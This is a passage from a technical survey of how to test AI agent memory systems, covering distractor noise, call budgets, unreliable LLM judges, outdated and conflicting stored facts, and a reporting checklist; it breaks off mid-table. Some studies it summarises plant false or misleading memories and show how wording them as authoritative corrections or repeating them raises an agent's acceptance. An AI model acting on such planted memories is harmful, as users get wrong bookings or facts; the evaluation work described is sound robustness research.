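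The queries also seem to require combining less evidence than the standard ones do. According to *MoM* (2026), a LongMemEval-S question has 1.9 evidence sessions on average.

The paper calls its design "evidence-preserving", a term that applies to the history each system received. Mem0 and MemOS can rewrite or merge what they store, and the researchers did not check whether the evidence remained in storage or whether the search returned it. A wrong answer within budget could therefore come from an error in storage, search, the reader or the judge.

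### What a single accuracy figure hides

Mem0 scores badly with all three models (13.0, 7.0 and 16.8 percent), but for different reasons. The 8B model usually stops within two calls and gives a wrong answer, while the larger models usually keep searching. A builder could not tell from the scores alone whether to improve the search results or the agent's rule for stopping.

The budget can even reverse a ranking. These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-8B and 400 added sessions:

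| Memory | Any number of calls | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.15 |
| LiCoMemory | 63.10 | 52.20 | 53.60 | 63.10 |

LiCoMemory is the better choice if the agent can make five calls, and HippoRAG is better if it can make only two. A second search also helped the plain baseline in *Memory Tax*, so extra calls are not in themselves a fault.

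With Qwen3-32B and 400 added sessions, two versions of MemOS, MemOS-text and MemOS-Tree, had similar Pass@2 scores of 2.8 and 2.4 percent. MemOS-text went over budget in 69.0 percent of runs, while MemOS-Tree gave a wrong answer within budget in 93.2 percent. Allowing MemOS-Tree six calls added no correct answers with Qwen3-32B, but raised its score from 26.6 to 37.8 percent with the 235B model.

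A large share of over-budget runs doesn't prove that allowing more calls would help, because some of those runs end with a wrong answer. LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B went over budget in 38.6 percent of runs, but only 10.9 percent of all runs went over budget and ended with a correct answer.

The two failure shares also depend on the step limit at which the program stops the agent. In an earlier set of LiCoMemory runs with a lower limit, Qwen3-8B appeared never to exceed two calls, and unfinished searches looked like wrong answers. Shao and colleagues repeated the runs that had used exactly two calls, this time allowing six steps. Across all five history sizes, the over-budget share rose from 0 to 37.65 percent and the wrong-within-budget share fell from 38.48 to 9.55 percent, while accuracy without a budget rose by only 1.71 points.

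### Distractors and a memory held in a trained model

*MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts information into a language model's weights instead of a searchable store. In its system, MeMo, one model first turns a document collection into hundreds of thousands of questions and answers. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, learns to answer the questions without the documents. To answer a user, a third model breaks the request into smaller questions, sends them to the second model in up to 16 rounds, and combines the replies.

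The researchers compared MeMo with NV-Embed-V2, a dense retriever, and HippoRAG2, a newer version of HippoRAG. They tested the systems on MuSiQue and 300 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. Each collection first held only the evidence documents for all its questions, and then an equal number of distractors was added. For the two retrieval systems, they also tried twice as many distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen2.5-32B as the reader.

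| System | Benchmark | No distractors | Equal number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2 | BrowseComp-Plus | 56.89 | 50.67 | 49.44 |
| HippoRAG2 | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.33 | 56.11 | 50.78 |
| MeMo | BrowseComp-Plus | 53.67 | 54.22 | not reported |
| NV-Embed-V2 | MuSiQue | 42.30 | 37.47 | 33.03 |
| HippoRAG2 | MuSiQue | 47.33 | 42.17 | 41.70 |
| MeMo | MuSiQue | 50.07 | 48.30 | not reported |

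Adding an equal number of distractors lowered the retrieval systems' scores by up to 6.22 percentage points, while MeMo's score rose by 0.55 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.77 on the other. The "no distractors" label is a little misleading, because that collection already contains the evidence for every other question, which is irrelevant to the one being asked. The test therefore measures the effect of doubling an already crowded collection, which is closer to how an agent's store grows.

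The result is good evidence that a trained memory can resist this kind of noise, but it doesn't show that MeMo is the better memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, HippoRAG2 with distractors scored higher than MeMo. The budgets were also unequal, since the retrieval systems passed up to nine documents to the reader while MeMo allowed many rounds of follow-up questions. Limited to one round, MeMo scored 32.56 percent on BrowseComp-Plus and 37.57 percent on MuSiQue, below HippoRAG2 on both. The paper also reports MeMo's results from its best training epoch, which favours it.

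An agent's memory changes every day, but a trained memory is hard to update. When Quek and colleagues trained separate models on two halves of NarrativeQA and merged them, accuracy was 15.81 percent, compared with 26.85 percent for a single model trained on both halves. Full retraining avoids that loss but has to be repeated for each new batch of data.

### Why a small drop can come from a weak system

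Mody, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CraniMem*, summarise robustness in one number:

noise drop = F1 with clean memory − F1 with noisy memory

The CraniMem system compares each new input with the agent's current goal and discards it if the two have little in common. It puts the remaining inputs in a short buffer and periodically moves the most useful items into a graph. The researchers tested it on 100 HotpotQA questions by writing unrelated snippets into the same memory as the useful text. In the table, "plain search" means retrieval from the raw history, and the last column shows the drop in score as a fraction of the clean score.

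| System | Reader | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Noise drop | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 28% |
| Mem0 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.036 | 15% |
| CraniMem | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.312 | 0.011 | 3% |
| Plain search | Gemma-2-9B | 0.276 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 58% |
| CraniMem | Gemma-2-9B | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.015 | 4% |

A small noise drop can reflect a low clean score rather than robustness, and a system that always answers wrongly would have a noise drop of zero. Plain search with Qwen2.5-7B has a smaller noise drop than Mem0, but its clean score was already low, and Mem0's noisy score is almost three times as high. Plain search's noise drop is about six times as large with Gemma-2-9B as with Qwen2.5-7B, even though its noisy score with Gemma is higher than its clean score with Qwen.

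Dividing by the clean score helps, but it overlooks what the reader knows without any memory. A fairer measure is the share of the memory's contribution that noise removes:

share of benefit lost = (clean − noisy) / (clean − no memory)

In the MeMo test, Qwen2.5-32B without documents correctly answered none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and 17.03 percent of the MuSiQue questions. Adding an equal number of distractors therefore reduced HippoRAG2's gain over this no-document baseline by 10 percent on BrowseComp-Plus and 17 percent on MuSiQue, even though the drop in points was larger on BrowseComp-Plus.

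CraniMem scores highest and drops least with these readers. However, the plain search is a very weak baseline. It scores far below what Zeng and colleagues got from passages on HotpotQA with a stronger reader. The test also suits CraniMem's filter, because each question matches the goal that was active when the memory was written. If Ruth mentions her knee while the agent is fixing her spreadsheet, such a filter could discard the remark, even though the agent will need it the next time she flies.

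### Too few questions and unreliable judges

The CraniMem test has 100 questions, which is too few to measure a small loss in accuracy. Suppose noise turns 10 percent of answers from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, for a true loss of 5 points. The paired comparison used for choosing k then has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7.5 points with 100 questions, 3.4 with 500 and 2.4 with 1,000. Of these sizes, only 500 and 1,000 questions are enough to distinguish a 5-point loss from chance.

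Shao and colleagues found that adding 400 sessions to LoCoMo lowered scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The test had 282 questions, so most individual scores had margins of error of more than 5 points. The results are therefore too imprecise to show whether LoCoMo is less sensitive to noise or the test missed some of the damage. Penfield reports in *Proposal* that comparisons this imprecise are common, and that chance could explain 56 percent of the differences between systems in LoCoMo's question categories.

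Measuring the effect of irrelevant history also requires repeated runs. *EP-Mem* (2026) added two or three irrelevant sessions to each question, and one of its scores fell from 70 to 66 percent. The score with the added sessions averaged five runs, while the score without them came from an earlier experiment. The paper attributes most of the remaining drop to variation between runs. Running both conditions equally often would have tested this explanation.

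Most of these studies use a language model to grade the answers. If the true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, the reported accuracy is

a · (1 − r) + (1 − a) · f

When the true accuracy a falls, the reported score falls by (1 − f − r) times as much, where f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and r is the share of right answers it rejects. In *REMem* (2026), people checked 100 graded LoCoMo answers. The judge had accepted 5 of the 29 wrong ones and rejected 2 of the 71 right ones, so f was 0.17 and r was 0.03. At those rates, a true loss of 20 points would appear as a loss of 16. Auditors at penfieldlabs found that LoCoMo's judge accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers. If f were 0.63, a 20-point loss would appear as a loss of about 7, even if the judge never rejected a right answer.

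In other checks, judges agreed with people more often. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports more than 98 percent agreement, but on only 25 questions per benchmark. In *A-TMA* (2026), a person and the judge agreed on 93 of 100 outputs when they only separated acceptable answers from wrong ones, and on 80 when "partly correct" was a third option. Ordinary answers are probably easier to grade than ones written to fool the judge. Distractors may make a system's mistakes harder to grade, because an answer taken from a similar memory looks plausible. Testers should therefore grade a sample from both the clean runs and the noisiest ones by hand.

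Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge without checking its labels by hand. If the judge's error rates were the same at every history size, HippoRAG's true losses were larger than reported.

Judges can also be too severe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a judge to look for unsafe behaviour in agents with memory. The judge caught nearly every real case, but 31 to 50 percent of the cases it flagged were false positives.

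Some errors have nothing to do with judgement. *LazyMem* (2026) found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, close to the rate in the penfieldlabs audit. Bao and colleagues note that a zero in their LoCoMo scores could mean a wrong answer, a reply in the wrong format or a failed request, and they no longer have the raw replies to tell which. If longer inputs cause more failed requests, the resulting drop in scores would look like an effect of noise.

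### Easy distractors and outcomes that miss the damage

Every system looks robust if the added history doesn't compete with the evidence during retrieval. Random documents, such as those Zeng and colleagues added when comparing item sizes, seldom contain the names and preferences that confuse a search. Chats from other people have the same weakness, because a real memory store holds one person's remarks about the same trips, relatives and projects. A tester can instead simulate more conversations with the same user or, with permission, add that user's old sessions.

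Generated noise can also be recognizable by its style. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark with text and images, generates its evidence and filler with the same process. The paper then tests whether two trained classifiers can separate 698 evidence sessions from 698 filler sessions, and reports no difference that a system could exploit in practice. Someone building a test can run the same check with a simple text classifier. If the classifier finds the evidence without seeing the question, a memory system might do so too.

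A robustness test needs an outcome measure that can get worse. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users for testing recommender systems and disturbs their memories by deleting up to half of the recent history, shuffling its order, inserting stale items or dropping 30 percent of the memories at random. The success rate was 1.00 in every case, which the paper presents as evidence of graceful degradation.

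That success rate measures whether the simulation keeps running. A small trained policy makes most of the decisions. When it can't make one, a language model takes over, and if the model also fails, the program picks a valid action at random. A simulated user with a ruined memory can therefore finish every run while clicking on the wrong things.

Other results in the same paper show that memory does affect behaviour. Real users clicked on 30.0 percent of recommendations, the full agent on 29.6 percent and the agent without memory on 27.8 percent. In another test, noise in 30 percent of the history lowered the main behaviour score by 6.7 percent. The tests that disturbed the agent's memory should have used a behavioural measure like these.

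Yes-or-no questions can hide damage in a similar way. If every question asks about something that happened, an agent that always says yes gets a perfect score at every level of noise. *eMEM* (2026), a memory for robots and other embodied agents, balances these with questions about equally concrete objects that were never in the scene, so an agent that always says yes will have a high false-alarm rate.

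### A reporting checklist

For every claim about scale, Shao and colleagues recommend reporting the agent, the memory interface, the range of history sizes, the evidence condition, the call budget and their four kinds of measurement. The list below adds the controls and checks that their test and the others lacked.

| Report | Details to give |
|---|---|
| System | Agent, reader, memory system and versions, retriever, reranker, and whether the store was rebuilt at each size |
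| Questions | Number of distinct questions, how many evidence sessions each needs, and which questions were removed |
| Noise | Source, number of sessions and tokens at each step, similarity to the evidence, and number of random selections |
| Leak check | How the tester looked for answers in the added sessions, and the score with those sessions alone |
| Controls | Scores with no memory, with the evidence only, with raw-history retrieval and, where it fits, with the full history |
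| Budgets | Limits on calls, retrieved tokens and agent steps, and whether the agent knew about them |
| Reliability | Pass@B at every step, with clean and noisy scores as well as the difference |
| Failures | Share wrong within budget, share over budget, and how many over-budget answers were correct |
| Search | Share of questions whose evidence was still stored, and share whose evidence reached the reader |
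| Effort | Median and 90th-percentile calls, time and tokens per question, and the cost of building the store |
| Breakdown point | The target, the last size that met it and the first that didn't |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for paired differences, and the number of repeated runs in each condition |
| Grading | Judge and prompt, error rates on hand-checked clean and noisy answers, and counts of failed requests |
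| Records | Every question, answer, grade and memory call, so that others can apply a different budget |

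## Testing with repeated, outdated and contradictory memories

Two noise tests can add the same number of items to memory but differ greatly in difficulty. Eight old requests for a window seat are far more likely to lead an agent to book Ruth the wrong seat than eight questions about spreadsheets are.

To measure the effect of this difference, a tester fixes the number of additions as well as the question and its evidence, and changes only how the additions relate to the answer. Ruth has preferred the aisle since June, so additions dated before June leave the correct answer unchanged:

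| Relation to the answer | Example of an added item |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Send the booking receipt to my work address." |
| Unrelated | "Why does this spreadsheet formula return an error?" |
| Repeated history | "Window seat again, please." |
| Conflicting value | "I'd rather have a middle seat from now on." |

### Adopting a change and keeping a fact

Ding and colleagues built their travel test, Controlled Memory Interference, in this way. It has two measures:

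- Update adoption, which the paper calls plasticity, is the share of cases in which the agent follows a valid, lasting change, such as Ruth's move to the aisle.
- Retention, which the paper calls stability, is the share of cases in which the agent keeps an established fact after a one-off exception, such as her window seat for the Alps.

The researchers first changed only the size of the store. In 50 travel cases, update adoption, averaged over lexical and dense retrieval, fell from 0.510 to 0.455 as the store grew from 3 to 135 items. Average adoption was lowest at 48 items, at about 0.40. Over the full range, adoption fell from 0.50 to 0.38 with dense retrieval but barely changed with lexical retrieval (0.52 to 0.53). Retention rose from 0.20 to 0.29.

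The agent scored low on this test from the start, so its score had less room to fall. The agent reads three items, so when the store holds only three, the search can't miss any of them, but the agent still failed on about half of the updates.

### Four relations, eight additions

The main experiment added 0, 2, 4 or 8 items of one kind to each of the 50 cases. BM25 or the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved the top three items, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them to answer. With nothing added, update adoption was 0.84 and retention was 0.92. The table gives the results with eight additions.

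| Retriever | Added items | Evidence in top three | Correct, given the evidence | Update adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Neutral | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lexical | Unrelated | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lexical | Repeated history | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Lexical | Conflicting values | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Dense | Neutral | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Dense | Unrelated | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
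| Dense | Repeated history | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Dense | Conflicting values | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Fifty cases are enough to detect differences this large. With lexical retrieval, conflicting values lowered update adoption by 0.48 more than unrelated items did (95 percent confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.62). The smallest such gap was 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40), for conflicting values with dense retrieval.

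With lexical retrieval, repeating the old value twice lowered update adoption to 0.50, and four or eight repetitions lowered it no further. This is probably because the original item and two repeats can already fill all three retrieval places. With dense retrieval, adoption fell more gradually, to 0.58 with two repetitions, 0.40 with four and 0.38 with eight.

Repeated history left the agent's retention of established facts at 0.92 with both retrievers. Resistance to change might have improved retention, but a score that high had little room to rise. Conflicting values lowered retention to 0.54 with dense retrieval, so the agent got worse at both tasks in that condition.

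These scores may overstate how well an agent would do in real use, because the model had instructions to follow the latest lasting update in one test and to ignore one-off requests in the other. Ruth's agent would not have those instructions. On the other hand, the model saw only the text of each item, without the date the agent saved it, and dates might have helped.

### Where the loss occurs

When memories contained conflicting values, lexical search found the current value in 17 of 50 cases, and the agent used it every time. In the other 33, the search returned only competing values, so no agent could have identified the current one. The builder of such a system should therefore focus on improving the search.

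Even with a perfect search, the agent would probably still get some answers wrong. Seventeen successes out of 17 are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 80 percent, and those cases may have been easier than the rest. With nothing added, the agent adopted 84 percent of updates, which is a more realistic ceiling.

That ceiling also helps to divide the loss in the other rows. If interference harmed only the search, update adoption would equal the share of cases with the evidence in the top three, multiplied by 0.84:

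| Retriever and added items | Expected if only the search got worse | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical, repeated history | 0.66 × 0.84 = 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Dense, repeated history | 0.48 × 0.84 = 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Dense, conflicting values | 0.54 × 0.84 = 0.45 | 0.40 |

Dense retrieval fails both before and after the search returns its results, as Ding and colleagues stress, but the search accounts for most of the loss in all three rows.

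The cutoff of three items makes search failures more likely. A system that passes on 15 items would probably give the reader most of this small store, so its errors would depend on how well the reader chooses between old and new values.

With lexical retrieval and repeated history, a third of the top-three lists contained neither the evidence nor any item labelled in the log as competing. Repeats had presumably taken those places, but they aren't labelled as competing. Labelling repeats separately would make this failure visible in tests that copy the design.

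### Other datasets and embedding models

Ding and colleagues also built cases from four other benchmarks. Users' preferences change in PERMA and HorizonBench, and facts change in MEME and LongMemEval. The store again grew to 135 items, but the added items were old values of the fact in question.

| Source | Cases | Change in update adoption, lexical | Change, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 50 | −0.72 | −0.04 |
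| LongMemEval | 46 | −0.83 | −0.04 |
| HorizonBench | 50 | −0.94 | −0.12 |
| MEME | 50 | −0.86 | −0.12 |

Retention changed by at most 0.022. In the travel test, growing the memory to the same size did not hurt lexical retrieval, so how the items relate to the answer matters far more than how many there are.

The results don't establish that dense retrieval is safer. It lost little on these four sources but 0.44 on the travel cases with only eight conflicting items, and the paper doesn't isolate the reason. Losses also vary by embedding model. Across four models on the travel cases, eight repeats lowered the share of cases with the evidence in the top three by 0.22 to 0.68, and eight conflicting values lowered it by 0.42 to 0.58. Even unrelated items lowered it by 0.32 with E5-Mistral, compared with 0.06 with NV-Embed-v2.

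A separate test placed one false item in a store of 24 and varied its wording, with 100 travel cases per condition. The agent accepted the false item in at most 2 percent of cases when it was merely recent. When the item was worded as a lasting update, acceptance rose to 23 percent with lexical retrieval and 12 percent with dense retrieval. When it was worded as an authoritative correction, the rates were 26 percent with lexical retrieval and 14 percent with dense.

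The paper concludes that recency alone has little effect, but in its appendix, agents with lexical retrieval accepted a single recent falsehood in 36 to 47 percent of cases from the other four sources. Repetition did more harm with dense retrieval. On HorizonBench, three copies of a falsehood raised acceptance from 12 to 92 percent, with 200 cases per condition.

### A selector trained on conflicts

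The same cases can also be used for training. Ding and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose, for each query, whether the search gives lexical scores a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The classifier uses 18 signals available at search time, such as how far the best item leads the rest and how many candidates are near-copies. They trained one version on ordinary cases only and another on a mix that, for most sources, contained 630 ordinary cases and 210 cases in which an update was surrounded by conflicting items.

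The table gives the share of correct answers when the store contained conflicts, along with the average lexical weight. The last column shows how often the second version ranked the current value above every old one.

| Source | Correct, ordinary training | Correct, conflicts added | Lexical weight, before and after | Current value ranked above old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.26 |
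| PERMA | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.29 | 0.30 |
| LongMemEval | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.53 | 0.07 |
| HorizonBench | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.17 | 0.01 |
| MEME | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.54 | 0.60 |

Each row is based on 70 test queries, which are variants of only ten cases, so the size of each gain is uncertain. For example, the gain for travel is 0.30, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.49. Scores did not fall when there were no conflicts.

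On four of the five sources, the training mostly shifted weight towards dense retrieval, which already handled old values well on those sources. A fixed preference for dense retrieval might have produced much of the same gain, but the answer test did not include that baseline. The last column also shows that the selector rarely resolves a conflict. It gets the current value into the top three alongside an old one, so the reader still has to choose between them.

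The selector did not transfer between embedding models. Ding and colleagues compared it with a fixed mix of the two retrievers, measuring how often each ranked the current value above the old ones. The selector trained with Qwen's embeddings raised that share by 14.4 points with Qwen, but lowered it by 0.9 points with E5-Mistral, 0.3 with NV-Embed-v2 and 5.3 with Linq-Embed-Mistral. After retraining, the selector gained 15.0 points over the fixed mix with E5-Mistral, but only 2.2 with NV-Embed-v2 and 0.3 with Linq-Embed-Mistral. A builder who changes the embedding model has to retrain the selector and check that it still outperforms the fixed mix.

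### Tests modelled on experiments with people

Psychologists have long studied how new information disturbs old memories. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, adapted four of their experiments into a test called MemProbe:

- In interference tests, a person learns one association and later a competing one. For an agent, a valid update competes with the old value and with similar facts.
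- In misinformation tests, a misleading detail arrives after the event. For an agent, it may come from a rumour, an outdated tool result or the assistant's own mistake.
- In consolidation tests, a well-rehearsed memory meets a challenge. The agent should give up a fact confirmed many times less readily than one mentioned once.
- In reconsolidation tests, a person recalls a memory just before new information arrives. The agent should accept good evidence at that point but not speculation.

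The test has 56 episodes, 14 for each experiment, averaging 22 sessions each. Its 224 questions cover the current value, the previous value, whether anything changed, who said so and in what order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, always with Gemini 3 Flash as the reader.

| System | All questions | Episodes with a valid update | Episodes where the fact should stay | Previous value | Source |
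|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 88.8 | not reported | not reported | 100 | 66.1 |
| A-Mem | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 96 | 64.5 |
| Plain search of sessions | 68.3 | not reported | not reported | 75 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 68 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 96 | 41.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 89 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 71 | 17.7 |

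LangMem, which extracts and merges facts, and Graphiti, which stores dated facts in a graph, had overall scores too close to show which is better. Graphiti was much better on previous values, while LangMem was better on current ones (80 percent against Graphiti's 66 percent). LangMem needs to keep old versions of facts, and Graphiti needs to make the current version easier to identify.

The two columns on episodes, which the paper calls plasticity and stability, count every question in an episode, including those about sources. They therefore don't measure the same things as the travel test, and Mem0's 28.6 percent doesn't mean that it missed 71 percent of the updates.

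Ding and Wu inspected each wrong answer about a source by hand. In 20 of Mem0's 27 errors, the text that reached the reader no longer included the source of the information. A-Mem, which keeps more of the original conversation, made 8 errors, and only 2 were of this kind. Saving the speaker with each item would prevent this loss, which a better reader can't repair.

Twelve episodes split an update across two sessions. For example, Ruth might say in one session that her seat preference has changed and name the new seat in another. The reader gave the current value in 1 of the 12 episodes with the plain search, and in 11 when it received all the relevant sessions. Labelling the retrieved sessions with their order didn't improve the score, because order can't help when half of the update is missing. A second search is a more promising fix.

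A builder doesn't need to reproduce all four experiments, because the six memory systems' scores on any two experiments were highly correlated (0.93 on average). The correlation between scores on different kinds of question was lower (0.78), so varying the questions reveals more than varying the experiment. On a second set of 40 episodes with new facts, A-Mem again ranked first and Mem0 last, but MemoryOS moved from fifth to third, so rankings in the middle are unreliable.

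### Facts that change dozens of times

The travel and MemProbe cases mostly involve a single change. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also cited as MINT-Eval and LongMINT, tests histories with 86 updates on average. Its 15,600 questions cover short stories of people moving objects, as well as the dialogue, Wikipedia edits and code changes already mentioned. The comparison of eleven memory systems by He and colleagues drew on this benchmark.

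Seven systems averaged 27.9 percent. They found the latest value 47.5 percent of the time and an earlier value 21.0 percent of the time, and they answered 26.5 percent of the questions that combine several versions.

The paper names retrieval and memory construction as the main bottleneck, but its figures suggest that the reader limits accuracy almost as much. On Wikipedia revisions, the evidence reached the reader for 58.3 percent of questions, and accuracy was 33.1 percent. The reader succeeded on 33.1 / 58.3 = 57 percent of the questions for which it had the evidence. Accuracy would rise to about 57 percent with a perfect search and the same reader, or to about 58 percent with the same search and a perfect reader.

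The low score for reading the full history, 21.0 percent, is also misleading, because the model in that comparison could read only 65,000 tokens, less than half of the average history. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which can read a million tokens, scored highest when given the full history and correctly answered over 80 percent of the questions about a single value.

Accuracy on earlier values fell as more revisions came after them. In the short stories, adding dates to both the facts and the questions removed much of that loss. Ruth's agent would benefit less, because she says "my usual seat" without giving a date.

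The trained memory systems rarely revised what they had stored. Insertions made up 87.6 percent of AtomMem's operations and 65.9 percent of Mem-α's, so old versions piled up. SimpleMem had the opposite problem because it is instructed to avoid duplicates. That suits chats, but successive Wikipedia revisions are nearly identical, and the answer often lies in the small difference between them. SimpleMem scored 67.7 percent on the stories and 12.7 percent on the revisions.

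One experiment added up to five sentences between the facts of each story. Sentences from novels hurt the plain search more than sentences written in the style of the stories, because the search retrieved them more often. The researchers had removed any sentence that shared its subject and object with a fact, so the sentences in the stories' style resembled the evidence but did not offer competing answers. The result therefore may not contradict the rule that text resembling the evidence does more harm.

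Other studies tested models with every version of a value in the context. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that older values disrupted the recall of newer ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, and that over 97 percent of wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that as updates accumulate, models first return values that only recently became outdated, then much older ones, and finally values that never appeared. Testers should therefore record which wrong value the agent gave.

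### Plausible errors and obvious nonsense

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use real calendars, notes and email. For four tasks, they moved key requirements from the prompt into the agent's memory, then added irrelevant entries, plausible but wrong ones, or contradictory versions of the requirements. The scores, out of 100, are for Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Task | Memory unchanged | Irrelevant | Misleading | Conflicting |
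|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking conferences | 77 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Administering a benchmark | 85 | 56 | 35 | 49 |
| Watching competitors | 62 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Sorting email | 45 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Average | 67.3 | 44.0 | 33.8 | 37.3 |

The researchers acknowledge that four tasks and one model are too few for a general ranking. The conference task dominates the averages, and its score fell by the same amount in every condition. Without that task, the average loss is 13 points for irrelevant entries, 27 for misleading ones and 22 for conflicting ones.

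A larger experiment, *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), found a sharper contrast. To test a theory that dreams help brains generalise by distorting experience, Zou had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite its memory each night from that day's conversations, for ten simulated days. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted up to 40 percent of the messages with either plausible wrong details or text from *Moby-Dick*. The study used three histories with 84 answerable questions each and ran every condition once per history.

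With clean conversations, the agent later answered 76 percent of the questions. At the highest rate of corruption, wrong details lowered this to 60 percent, while random text left it at 76. Wrong details had altered the answer in 37 percent of the messages that contained one, and random text in 40 percent, so the drop was not caused by more answers being altered. The model recognised the random text as nonsense. In one run with random text, its memory contained 112 notes that marked content as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. In a run with wrong details, it contained one such note.

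A correct copy elsewhere in the conversation gave little protection against wrong details. When at least one message still had the right answer, the agent was correct on 79 percent of 57 questions with random text but on only 40 percent of 67 questions with wrong details. The agent read its whole memory without searching it, so most of these errors arose when it wrote the memory. A system that rewrites conversations into memory needs a test of whether the memory it writes keeps both versions when two messages disagree.

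Both studies suggest that random text is a weak test of a capable model, though it can still reveal a poor retriever, as the sentences from novels did.

### Which relations to test first

A builder with limited time should first test old values of the same fact, because they caused the largest losses with lexical retrieval and are certain to accumulate in a real store. The next test should repeat the old value, starting with two repetitions. One-off exceptions should come third, since any fix that favours new items could make the agent treat an exception as permanent. Updates split across sessions and plausible false statements can come later. The control for each test is the same number of unrelated items.

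Ready-made test cases exist for several of these problems. *ROAM* (2026) adds up to eight look-alike memories to each of 470 LongMemEval questions while keeping the evidence fixed. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates true updates from false contradictions and from facts that hold only under some condition, such as preferring an aisle seat on long flights and a window seat on short ones. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests how agents handle conflicts that have no correct answer.

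For each case, the log should record which versions were stored, which reached the reader and which the agent used. *StaleBench* likewise counts outdated answers separately from missing ones.

| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Only old values reach the reader | Search | Collapse repeats and pass on more items |
| Old and current values both arrive, and the agent uses the old one | Presentation or reader | Print dates and sort by them, then try a stronger reader |
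| The agent knows of a change but not the new value | Search | Search again, or add neighbouring turns |
| The current value is right but the earlier one is gone | Storage | Keep replaced versions |
| The value is right but its source is missing | Storage | Save the speaker and date with each item |
| One-off requests become defaults | Storage or reader | Save how long each request applies |
| Unrelated items also cause losses | Retriever | Change the embedding model or add a reranker |

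If old values still crowd out the current one, the store can mark them as replaced so that the search skips them. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a store that gave each fact a key, such as "Ruth, seat", put replaced values into none of 1,200 prompts. Without keys, the same store put replaced values into 70.3 percent of prompts, although the test revised facts unusually often.

Memory systems can retire facts that are still true when the keys they use to match memories are too broad. When *TASK Memory* (2026) matched items by subject alone, it wrongly retired 47 percent of the memories in a store with several facts per subject. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that replaced the record of a permanent allergy with that of a passing cold because it had filed both under the user's state of health.

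The way a system displays old values also matters. *Ground Truth First* reports 79 of 81 correct answers to questions about past values when the current item mentioned the old value in a sentence, and 72 when the reader saw the replaced items separately. A test of how a system marks old values should include pairs of facts about one subject that must both be kept, such as Ruth's sesame allergy and her vegetarian diet.

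## Testing memories of past tasks and skills

Besides facts, an agent's store can hold records of past tasks, lessons drawn from them, and skills, which are procedures or code the agent can run again. When a similar task comes up, the search returns these items and the model uses them as examples.

A bad match is therefore riskier than with facts. Suppose Ruth asks for a flight and the search returns the record of an earlier booking, which she paid for with a voucher that has now been used up. The agent may copy the steps, enter the voucher again and fail at the payment page. Without memory, it would have used her card and succeeded. A test of this kind of memory has to count the tasks that fail because of memory separately from those that succeed because of it.

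### How closely agents copy stored attempts

Copying from records of similar tasks can help an agent a great deal. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, complete records of similar household tasks in ALFWorld, and its success rate rose from 29.9 to 83.6 percent without any training. The records came from a scripted expert, so records of an agent's own attempts would probably help less.

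Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that fill the store themselves. They tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It retrieves four past cases for each of 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take. It retrieves one past case for each of 2,000 traffic situations.
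- CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of network attack. It retrieves three past cases for each of 1,200 samples.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and followed one of four rules for adding more: add nothing, add every attempt, add attempts that a language model judged successful, or add only attempts that matched the known answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the success rate in percent, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

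| Rule for adding | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
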